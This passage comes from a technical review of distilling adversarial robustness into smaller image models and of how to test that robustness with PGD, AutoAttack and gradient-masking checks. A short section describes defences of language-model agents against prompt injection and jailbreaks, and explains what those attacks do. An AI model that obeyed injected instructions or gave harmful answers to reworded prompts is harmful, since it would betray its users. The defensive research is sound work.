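FARE and AGFT leave the encoder as large as it was. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, use two ViT-L/14 teachers to train smaller students, among them ViT-B/32 (about 88 million parameters) and ResNet-50. The loss is the same weighted sum of two KL terms as in MTARD, with the original CLIP labelling clean images and a robust CLIP labelling attacked ones. The attack pushes the embedding of the perturbed image away from that of the clean one, as in FARE. (The printed loss applies the KL divergence to these distances instead of to predictions, which is probably a slip, since the surrounding text describes soft labels.)

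The weights depend on the teachers' confidence. Let ρ be the robust teacher's highest class probability divided by the ordinary teacher's. The robust weight is 1/(1 + exp(−λ(ρ − c))), where λ and c are constants, and the clean weight is 1 minus the robust weight. An image therefore counts for more in the robust term when the robust teacher is more confident relative to the ordinary teacher, whether or not its prediction is correct.

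The table shows ImageNet accuracy, with PGD attacks at 1/255. The baseline students learned only from the robust teacher. The last student uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

| Student | Baseline clean | Baseline robust | MMT-ARD clean | MMT-ARD robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 61.84% | 49.00% | 63.48% | 49.34% |
| ResNet-101 | 45.84% | 20.44% | 49.48% | 27.30% |
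| ResNet-50 | 43.92% | 23.92% | 46.56% | 25.36% |
| ViT-B/32 with LoRA | 43.24% | 22.46% | 45.76% | 23.06% |

The abstract claims a gain of 4.32 points in robust accuracy for ViT-B/32 over a baseline of 45.02%, but the results table lists the baseline as 49.00%, which reduces the gain to 0.34 points. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the same student is slightly less robust than its baseline (12.92% against 13.76%). Only ResNet-101 gained much robustness, and its baseline was oddly low, below that of the smaller ResNet-50.

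The confidence weights do not seem to matter much. A fixed ratio of 6 to 1 in favour of the robust teacher gave ViT-B/32 63.88% clean and 34.42% robust accuracy, apparently at 2/255, while the confidence weights gave 63.48% and 34.78%. Getting the ratio roughly right matters far more, since robust accuracy fell to 21.84% at 4 to 1.

Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) distill robustness without a robust teacher in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*. They noticed that attacks on one CLIP model often fail against a CLIP model with a different architecture. An unmodified ViT-B/16 can therefore fairly accurately label images that were attacked to fool a ViT-B/32 student, much as the non-robust peer does in PeerAiD. The two networks have about the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/32 uses larger patches and needs roughly a quarter of the computation of ViT-B/16.

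Their loss is KL(S(x′) || P(x′)), where P is the unmodified CLIP. The student comes first because their definition of KL weights the logarithms by the student's probabilities. Used alone, this loss cut the student's clean accuracy on Food101, a set of food photographs, from 75% to 61%. Fu and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up at a low learning rate, using the teacher's predictions for clean images as targets, and keep a running average of the weights. At the start of every epoch in the main phase, they replace the student's weights with an equal mix of its current weights and this average.

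### Learning prompts instead of weights

Adversarial prompt distillation (APD) changes even less of the model. In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) freeze all of CLIP's weights and learn only "prompts", which are extra vectors inserted into the layers of both encoders. This takes just 16 training images per class.

Teacher and student are two copies of the same CLIP, so nothing gets smaller, and neither is robust at the start. The student's attack and outer loss are the same as in ARD. The teacher learns at the same time, with the loss

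CE(y, T(x)) + β · KL(S(x′) || T(x))

The second term makes the teacher's labels easier for the student to match. The best β was 0.2. Above 0.4, the teacher's accuracy fell and the student became worse on both clean and attacked images. Distilling from a teacher that was tuned beforehand and then frozen also beat the methods without distillation, but by a smaller margin.

The table averages 11 datasets, with PGD-100 at 1/255. The first two rows show adversarial prompt tuning without a teacher.

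| Method | ViT-B/16 clean | ViT-B/16 robust | ViT-L/14 clean | ViT-L/14 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the text encoder only | 74.42% | 3.86% | 82.89% | 38.03% |
| Prompts in both encoders | 70.98% | 43.78% | 78.49% | 69.19% |
| APD | 75.73% | 48.38% | 81.58% | 73.53% |

Distillation added about four points of robustness and three to five points of clean accuracy for either encoder. This is surprising because labels from a non-robust teacher were harmful in Zi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. One likely reason is that CLIP's labels contain information learned from 400 million images, which a student with 16 images per class could not get from hard labels.

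The ViT-L/14 figures are probably too high. The test attack used a step of 1/255, as large as the entire perturbation limit, so it could not make fine adjustments. With prompts only in the text encoder, the image encoder is the original CLIP encoder, yet the model still scored 38.03%. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% for ViT-L/14 at 2/255 with stronger attacks. Luo and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on ViT-B/16. All methods lost considerable accuracy, but APD still led the best rival method by 3.42 points.

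### Has anyone tested the finding about confident teachers?

Nobody seems to have tested whether confident robust teachers harm students in this setting. Lee and Chung established the effect with fixed-class image classifiers. A comparable experiment would distil several robust CLIPs into the same small student and check whether each teacher's entropy on the images the student cannot learn predicts the student's robustness. All the teachers would need the same prompts and the same rule for setting the temperature, since both affect CLIP's entropy.

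The indirect evidence is mixed. AGFT lowers the teacher's confidence and gets good results, but its teacher is the original, non-robust model. *MMT-ARD* gives the robust teacher more weight when it is certain, the reverse of SAAD, and performs about as well as it does with fixed weights. Fu and colleagues' teacher is useful because attacks on the student do not transfer to it, whereas the best CIFAR-10 teachers had the most transferable samples.

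The problem may also be milder here because FARE fine-tunes for only two epochs, whereas confident labels caused harm on CIFAR-10 late in training, after about a hundred epochs. A small student that trains for much longer would be at greater risk.

### Robustness to changed data

CLIP can pass on its robustness to changed data without any robust fine-tuning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, trained students on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches and artistic renditions. Their method, discrete adversarial distillation (DAD), prepares extra training images in these steps:

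1. Attack the teacher instead of the student.
2. Pass the attacked image through a VQGAN, a network that encodes an image as entries from a fixed visual codebook and redraws it from them. This turns the pixel noise into a more natural-looking change.
3. Keep the redrawn image only if the teacher still classifies it correctly.

With Q(x′) for the redrawn image, the loss is

CE(y, S(x)) + KL(T(x) || S(x)) + KL(T(Q(x′)) || S(Q(x′)))

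The attacks do not depend on the student, so one set of adversarial images can be used throughout training. In total, this takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for ten-step adversarial training.

The teacher in the table is ViT-L/14. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, which is why that network scores zero.

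| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (teacher) | 79.9% | 87.7% | 61.6% | 64.2% |
| ViT-B/16, no teacher | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 19.0% |
| ViT-B/16, DAD | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
| ResNet-50, no teacher | 76.1% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, DAD | 75.7% | 51.6% | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| ResNet-34, no teacher | 66.5% | 32.4% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
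| ResNet-34, DAD | 63.6% | 46.0% | 29.1% | 4.5% |

Even ResNet-34, with less than a tenth of the teacher's parameters, gained almost 14 points on ImageNet-R, though it lost three on ordinary ImageNet. The teacher's labels matter as much as the redrawn images, since ViT-B/16 trained on those images without distillation reached 51.7% on ImageNet-R, about halfway between the first and last results.

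The students also inherited CLIP's weaknesses. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and artificial snow, CLIP does worse than several ordinary networks, and the ViT-B/16 student did worse than networks trained with two rival augmentation methods.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the losses of ARD and RSLAD on the same redrawn images. The ViT-B/16 student reached 55.6% on ImageNet-R with ARD's loss and 55.9% with RSLAD's, about nine points below DAD. Both losses use the teacher's prediction for the original photograph as the target, while DAD uses the teacher's prediction for the redrawn image. In RSLAD on CIFAR-10, the choice of target made almost no difference to the outer loss. It probably matters more for redrawn images because redrawing can change what the image shows.

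In these experiments, all four student architectures did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with ViT-L/14 as the teacher than with the less robust CLIP ResNet-101. This is consistent with robust saturation, which concerns worst-case perturbations. DAD never trains the student against attacks on itself, so its gains on sketches don't show that the student resists attacks. FARE at 4/255 lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet-R images from 87.9% to 80.2%, so improving adversarial robustness can reduce robustness to distribution shift.

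### Language models

Two papers from October 2026 apply the same idea to text. *RAISED* (2026) defends AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the agent reads. A frozen copy of the model first works through a task with clean material, and the program records its probabilities qᵢ for each next token (a word or part of a word). The student starts from the same weights and learns with the loss

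Σᵢ KL(qᵢ || S(hᵢ′))

where hᵢ′ is the preceding text, either clean or with an injection added. The target is the same in both cases, as in RSLAD. The clean examples keep the student close to the original model, and the injected ones train it to carry on as if the injection were absent.

A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so *RAISED* stores only the probabilities of the teacher's K most likely tokens and the sum of the rest. Merging outcomes this way never increases the KL divergence, and it lets the student redistribute probability among the merged tokens without penalty.

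Distilling on text, unlike image classification, also requires choosing which model's output to compare the two models on. *RAISED* uses the frozen model's output. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), which concerns jailbreaks (prompts reworded to get a harmful answer), describes an alternative called on-policy distillation. In this method, the student generates a response, and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every point in it. This trains the student on its own mistakes, including those at the start of a harmful answer, which the teacher's good responses would not contain. Teacher and student can again be copies of one model that differ only in the prompt they receive.

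## Testing whether the student is robust

A robust accuracy is only an upper limit. It counts the images on which one attack failed, and a better attack may succeed on some of them. A sensible test therefore starts with cheap attacks and works up to expensive ones:

1. Fix the perturbation limit before training.
2. Set aside some training images, and use PGD accuracy on those to choose the checkpoint.
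3. Run PGD on the test set, which catches bugs and total failures within minutes.
4. Run AutoAttack on the whole test set.
5. Attack the student in ways that exploit how it was trained.

Reports of robust accuracy should state the exact perturbation limit. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested the public TRADES WRN-34-10 at a limit of 0.031 and measured 53.08% robust accuracy. Zi and colleagues list the same figure for their teacher at 8/255, which is 0.0314, so it probably comes from the slightly easier test. This difference matters little, unlike the differences between papers on CLIP.

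### Why PGD is only a first check

Even "PGD-20" can refer to attacks with different settings, such as the step size. Zi and colleagues ran two such versions, and their RSLAD-trained ResNet-18 scored 54.24% under the first and 55.94% under the second. The choice of version also changes the ranking of methods, as TRADES beats ARD by 0.61 points under the first but loses by 0.52 under the second.

Croce and Hein blame PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss. Their results suggest that the loss matters more. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%, while keeping the step fixed and switching to a loss based on the gap between logits lowered it to about 50.4%.

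### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
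- APGD-T runs the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

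The DLR loss solves the problem of inflated logits that discredited defensive distillation. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 6, 2 and 0 with the first class correct, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is −(6 − 2)/(6 − 0), or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 30 leaves this loss unchanged but would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

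The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 for the TRADES network and two other defences, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES WRN-34-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
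| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

APGD-T alone would have been enough for the TRADES network. The cross-entropy attack was almost useless on the second network, and FAB failed on every image that the third network had classified correctly.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks, and the gap exceeded ten points for 13 of those networks. Croce and Hein still describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the strongest possible attack.

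### How training against a KL attack can mislead PGD

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES, which trains against a KL attack, sometimes produces networks whose robustness PGD greatly overestimates. The two runs in the table used CIFAR-100 and differed only in their random seed.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | Square | AutoAttack |
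|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone who compared these runs by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the second, which is about half as robust.

Training is supposed to make the network's outputs similar throughout the box of allowed changes, but it can make the loss surface so jagged that gradient steps no longer find the changed inputs on which the prediction differs from the clean one. In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined closely, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, so the attacks were helping the network. The gradient of the KL term spiked at the start of the instability, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady.

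Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

RSLAD also trains against a KL attack, but its target comes from a frozen teacher, so only one of the two predictions can change, which may make it safer. Zi and colleagues' RSLAD student is 4.45 points more accurate under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. The gap is the same for TRADES and 5.28 points for plain adversarial training.

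### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

On datasets with more classes, PGD overestimates the robustness of distilled students more than it does for networks trained on hard labels. The table gives Lee and Chung's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. "C&W" is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that compares the correct logit with the largest incorrect one.

| Method | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack | PGD-20 minus AutoAttack |
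|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 19.65% | 19.79% | 18.66% | 0.99 |
| TRADES | 25.12% | 23.11% | 22.32% | 2.80 |
| ARD | 24.97% | 22.22% | 20.84% | 4.13 |
| IAD | 25.21% | 22.41% | 21.00% | 4.21 |
| SAAD | 32.71% | 29.36% | 27.58% | 5.13 |

TRADES, ARD and IAD are nearly tied under PGD, but TRADES leads both by more than a point under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.76 points for plain adversarial training and 6.72 for ARD.

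Most of the gap seems to come from the attack's loss rather than from broken gradients, since switching from PGD to C&W accounts for about two thirds of it for both ARD and SAAD. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. A student trained on soft labels spreads probability over many wrong classes, so the attack raises all of them a little, even though raising one above the correct class would be enough.

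A PGD gain of a point or two over TRADES is therefore weak evidence of a distilled student's robustness on CIFAR-100. The same caution applies to *CIARD*'s comparisons with B-MTARD.

### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking was once very common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks and found that seven relied on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three forms, in which gradients are missing or numerically wrong, are random because the defence is random, or explode or vanish. Distilled students are normally deterministic, so the likely problems are a saturated softmax and a jagged loss surface.

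*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign that the white-box evaluation is unreliable. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than PGD, PGD must have missed some adversarial examples. The unstable TRADES run above shows this clearly.

Robust accuracy that stays high as the perturbation limit grows is another warning that the attack may be failing. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 128/255 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. If accuracy under PGD is 30% at this limit, PGD is failing. For most networks, accuracy should be near zero at much smaller limits.

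Li and colleagues also use a numerical measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss if the network were linear:

FOSC = ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

where g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x′. A value near zero normally means that the attack has converged, and a large one that it has stopped in a poor place. FOSC jumped when TRADES runs became unstable. But it is also zero when the gradient itself is zero, so it can detect a jagged surface and still miss a saturated softmax. Checking what share of the gradient entries are exactly zero covers that case.

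Passing these checks does not prove that a student is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that researchers had begun to treat five common signs of masking as a sufficient test, although some defences that mask gradients don't show them.

### Black-box checks of RSLAD and SAAD

Zi and colleagues ran two kinds of black-box test on their best checkpoints. In the first, a transfer test, they generated attacks on a separate, adversarially trained ResNet-50 and applied them to the student. The second was Square Attack. The table shows their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10.

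| Method | PGD-20 on the student | PGD-20 transferred from ResNet-50 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.11% | 60.84% | 54.27% | 45.83% |
| TRADES | 53.68% | 62.20% | 55.13% | 49.23% |
| ARD | 54.20% | 63.49% | 56.89% | 49.19% |
| RSLAD | 55.94% | 64.11% | 57.90% | 51.49% |

Both black-box attacks are weaker than white-box PGD for every method, as expected, so RSLAD shows no sign of gradient masking. Its lead over ARD is smaller under Square Attack (1.0 point) than under AutoAttack (2.3 points).

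Besides Square Attack, Lee and Chung tried two other black-box attacks on the SAAD student of the Gowal WRN-28-10, allowing each 40,000 queries. RayS uses only the predicted class, while SPSA uses the network's scores. The student's accuracy was 55.47% under RayS and 60.00% under SPSA, compared with 49.67% and 53.83% for IGDM. Both SAAD accuracies exceed its 52.89% under PGD, which is consistent with the earlier Square Attack result.

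### Attacks fitted to the student

Standard attacks don't account for how a particular student was trained. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist of common mistakes but calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and says evaluators must consider each one in the context of the specific defence.

For a distilled student, three extra attacks seem worthwhile:

- Run PGD on the loss that the training attack used, such as KL(T(x) || S(x′)) for RSLAD, and count the image as broken if the label changes at any step. This loss can also rise because the student becomes more confident in the right answer, so it should supplement a logit-gap loss and not replace it.
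- Divide the logits by the training temperature and repeat the gradient attacks.
- Generate attacks on the teacher, or on a second student of the same teacher, and use the results as starting points for PGD on the student. A student that imitates its teacher closely probably shares some of its weaknesses.

If the student is an ordinary network with gradients that attacks can follow, these attacks may not find many adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. In the one case where AutoAttack did not beat a published result, it came within 0.03 points of a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. But Zi et al. and Lee and Chung both rely on standard attacks, so we can only guess how large the remaining error is.

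### Changed data and unseen attacks

Images and attacks may also differ from those in the student's training. Lee and Chung tested this with OODRobustBench, a benchmark that shifts either the data or the attack. The shifted data include corruptions such as noise and blur. The six types of unseen attack include some with larger limits and some that do not restrict the change to each pixel value. All students in the table are ResNet-18s with the Gowal WRN-28-10 as teacher.

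| Method | AutoAttack, ordinary data | Clean accuracy, shifted data | Robust accuracy, shifted data | Accuracy under unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 73.92% | 25.87% | 18.25% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 74.97% | 27.25% | 20.77% |
| IGDM | 44.76% | 71.19% | 30.40% | 24.83% |
| SAAD | 50.35% | 74.47% | 35.36% | 27.19% |
| SAAD-C | 49.72% | 76.34% | 34.52% | 26.06% |

Robust accuracy on shifted data is 13 to 15 points below the AutoAttack figure for every method in the table. SAAD keeps most of its lead on shifted data but does not seem especially resistant to the shift, and RSLAD has slightly higher clean accuracy there. Under unseen attacks, SAAD's lead over IGDM shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.4.

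Even the best student withstands the unseen attacks on little more than a quarter of the images. An AutoAttack score at 8/255 is therefore a poor measure of a student's robustness to an attacker not bound by that limit.

### Checkpoints and training length

The choice of checkpoint can change a ranking as much as the choice of attack. Zi and colleagues trained the older methods for their original number of epochs and again for 300, the number they used for RSLAD. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

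| Method | Original epochs | Best | Last | Best of 300 | Last of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 100 | 45.83% | 43.64% | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| TRADES | 100 | 49.23% | 49.27% | 49.50% | 47.59% |
| ARD | 200 | 49.19% | 48.90% | 49.70% | 48.72% |
| IAD | 200 | 49.10% | 48.48% | 49.54% | 48.60% |
| RSLAD | 300 | 51.49% | 51.32% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

RSLAD comes first in every column, but its lead over plain adversarial training ranges from 5.7 points at their original best checkpoints to 10.3 points at the end of 300 epochs. TRADES leads ARD by 0.4 points at the last checkpoint of the original schedules but trails it by 1.1 points at the last of 300 epochs, because robust overfitting hurts TRADES more during longer training.

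Zi and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by accuracy under one version of PGD-20, which is why their "best" TRADES checkpoint is marginally worse under AutoAttack than the last one. They do not mention a held-out set. If they chose checkpoints on test images, the choice also favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more between epochs.

Weight averaging can have an even larger effect than the choice of checkpoint. With the Gowal WRN-28-10 as teacher, Lee and Chung raised RSLAD's AutoAttack accuracy from 40.57% to 46.60% by averaging the student's weights late in training. With the same distillation loss, RSLAD went from six points below their TRADES baseline to level with it.

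### Robustness by class

All of these figures are averages over classes. A student with 55% robust accuracy on eight classes and 30% on the other two averages 50%, the same as a student with 50% on every class. If one of the weak classes is the one that matters in use, the second student is a much better choice.

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (2023) studies this problem in distilled students, and *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2024) tries to reduce it through the soft labels. Zi and colleagues report only averages, so their tables don't show whether RSLAD helps the weakest classes or mainly the strong ones.

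Accuracy on the weakest class is hard to measure precisely because test sets have few images per class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, which raises the margin to about ten points. The lowest of 100 such noisy accuracies will usually be below the weakest class's true accuracy, so the average of the ten weakest classes is a steadier measure. Comparing the student with its teacher class by class would also show whether accuracy was already uneven before distillation.

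### A checklist for judging a claim

Before accepting that a new method produces a more robust student, a reader can ask:

1. Do all the methods use the same student architecture, training data and perturbation limit?
2. Does the paper report AutoAttack on the full test set? On a subset of 1,000 images, the margin of error is about three points.
3. Did held-out images decide which checkpoint to test, and does the paper give the last checkpoint as well?
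4. Did the rival methods get the same number of epochs, the same weight averaging and an equally suitable teacher?
5. Is there a TRADES baseline without a teacher, trained with the same code?
6. Is the gain larger than the spread between at least three random seeds?
7. Are black-box attacks weaker than white-box ones, and does accuracy fall close to zero at very large limits?
8. Did anyone try to break this particular student, for example by rescaling its logits or attacking it through its teacher?
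9. What happened to clean accuracy and to the weakest classes?

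## How much robustness survives in small students

Retention, the student's robust accuracy divided by the teacher's, matters to someone who already runs a large robust network and wants to shrink it. Someone who has to use a small network anyway and is wondering whether to distil will care about gain, which is the student's robust accuracy minus that of the same architecture trained with TRADES and no teacher.

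The two measures can rank students in opposite orders. Zi and colleagues' RSLAD student has 97% retention and a gain of 2.3 points, while Lee and Chung's SAAD student, distilled from the Bartoldson WRN-94-16, has 68% retention and a gain of 3.9 points. The table covers ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Each gain is measured against the TRADES result from the same paper, which is 49.23% for the two RSLAD rows and 46.46% for the others.

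| Method | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Retention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | TRADES ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% | 103% | 1.5 |
| RSLAD | TRADES WRN-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 97% | 2.3 |
| IGDM | Chen WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 53.45% | 94% | 7.0 |
| SAAD | Chen WRN-34-20 | 57.71% | 52.69% | 91% | 6.2 |
| SAAD | Gowal WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 50.35% | 79% | 3.9 |
| SAAD | Bartoldson WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 50.34% | 68% | 3.9 |
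| IGDM | Bartoldson WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.94% | 61% | −1.5 |

Retention depends mostly on the choice of teacher. The teachers' accuracies span more than 24 points, while the students' span fewer than nine, so retention falls as the teacher gets stronger, almost regardless of the student. The best students, at about 53%, came from the two Chen networks, which are only moderately robust by current standards. The Rebuffi WRN-70-16, whose own accuracy is 64.20%, produced a student that was nearly as good, at 52.28%.

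Retention also counts robustness that the student would have had without distillation. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher already has 93% of the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy, and RSLAD raised that to 97%. Goldblum and colleagues used ARD to distill a MobileNetV2 from a non-robust ResNet-18, and the student's retention is infinite because its teacher had no robust accuracy. Plain adversarial training made the same student network more robust than ARD did with that teacher.

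A fairer single figure is the share of the gap that distillation closes:

(student − baseline) / (teacher − baseline)

RSLAD with the WRN-34-10 closes 59% of the gap between TRADES and the teacher, IGDM with the Chen WRN-34-10 closes 67%, and SAAD with the Bartoldson network closes 14%. This percentage is useless when the teacher is hardly better than the baseline, because the gap, which is the denominator, is then close to zero.

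None of these measures shows whether the student and teacher withstand attacks on the same images. With accuracies of 51.49% and 53.08%, they could both withstand attacks on as little as 4.57% of the test set. The real overlap is surely far larger, but anyone replacing a large network with its student in a working system should measure it.

### Why the TRADES baselines differ

The two TRADES baselines differ by 2.8 points, more than RSLAD's gain, although both use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The main reason seems to be robust overfitting. Zi and colleagues trained with TRADES for 100 epochs and report the best checkpoint, while Lee and Chung trained for 200 epochs and apparently report the last checkpoint.

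When Zi and colleagues extended TRADES to 300 epochs, the last checkpoint scored 47.59%, which accounts for 1.6 of the 2.8 points. The remaining 1.1 points are about twice the standard deviation across Lee and Chung's seeds (0.57). That remainder could also come from weight decay, which Lee and Chung set to 0.0005 and Zi and colleagues set to 0.0002 for RSLAD.

Plain adversarial training fits the same explanation. Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 ended 300 epochs at 40.99%, almost exactly Lee and Chung's 40.85%.

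The gains of RSLAD and SAAD are closer than they look. After 300 epochs, RSLAD leads TRADES by 3.7 points, almost the same as SAAD's 3.9. Measured against the stronger baseline of 49.23%, SAAD's gain with the Bartoldson teacher would be only 1.1 points. This comparison is rough because it mixes two training set-ups, but it suggests that distillation offers less than the SAAD results imply to someone who already stops TRADES at the right epoch.

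### MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

RSLAD was also the most robust method in the other three combinations of student and dataset that Zi and colleagues tried. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack (AA) at the best checkpoint. The CIFAR-10 teacher is the TRADES WRN-34-10, and the CIFAR-100 teacher is a WRN-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues.

| Method | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10: clean | AA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100: clean | AA | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100: clean | AA |
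|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.48% | 46.32% | 57.46% | 21.79% | 56.85% | 24.71% |
| TRADES | 80.57% | 47.17% | 55.23% | 23.94% | 56.20% | 24.16% |
| ARD | 83.20% | 48.34% | 60.64% | 25.65% | 59.83% | 25.53% |
| IAD | 81.91% | 48.40% | 57.66% | 25.12% | 56.14% | 25.74% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 50.17% | 57.74% | 26.70% | 58.97% | 26.12% |
| Teacher | 84.92% | 53.08% | 60.86% | 30.03% | 60.86% | 30.03% |

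On CIFAR-100, ARD's ResNet-18 student has almost the same clean accuracy as its teacher and nearly three points more than RSLAD's student, but RSLAD's student is about one point more robust. RSLAD's student also matches the AutoAttack robustness of a WRN-34-10 in the same paper, which scored 26.78% with four times as many parameters.

The next table gives retention and gain for these students and for Lee and Chung's.

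| Student and dataset | Method | Teacher | Teacher's AA | TRADES AA | Student's AA | Retention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | TRADES WRN-34-10 | 53.08% | 47.17% | 50.17% | 95% | 3.0 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | SAAD | Gowal WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 46.50% | 48.29% | 76% | 1.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | SAAD | Bartoldson WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 46.50% | 49.88% | 68% | 3.4 |
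| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | Gowal WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 23.94% | 26.70% | 89% | 2.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | Gowal WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 24.16% | 26.12% | 87% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | SAAD | Wang WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 22.32% | 27.58% | 65% | 5.3 |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | ARD | Wang WRN-28-10 | 31.30% | 13.33% | 19.90% | 64% | 6.6 |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | SAAD | Wang WRN-28-10 | 31.30% | 13.33% | 23.42% | 75% | 10.1 |

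The smaller student does not consistently gain less. With RSLAD, MobileNetV2 gains more than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (3.0 points against 2.3) but less on CIFAR-100. With SAAD, it gains less than ResNet-18 from both CIFAR-10 teachers. MobileNetV2's CIFAR-100 gain with RSLAD is slightly overstated because it is measured against TRADES, which did worse there than plain adversarial training. RSLAD beats plain adversarial training by only 1.4 points.

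Tiny-ImageNet has by far the largest gain, and clean accuracy also rises, from 42.06% with TRADES to 57.16% with SAAD. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained their teacher networks on extra images generated by a diffusion model. Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 real training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so a student may have more to learn from such a teacher. CIFAR-100 also has 500 per class, and its SAAD gain lies between the other two. But results from one teacher and one student architecture are weak evidence, and a better-tuned TRADES baseline might shrink the gain.

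Students seem to retain more of their teacher's robustness when tested with weaker attacks. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 student trained with RSLAD reaches 94% of its teacher's accuracy under one version of PGD-20, compared with 89% under AutoAttack.

### What ARD achieved at 5% of the size

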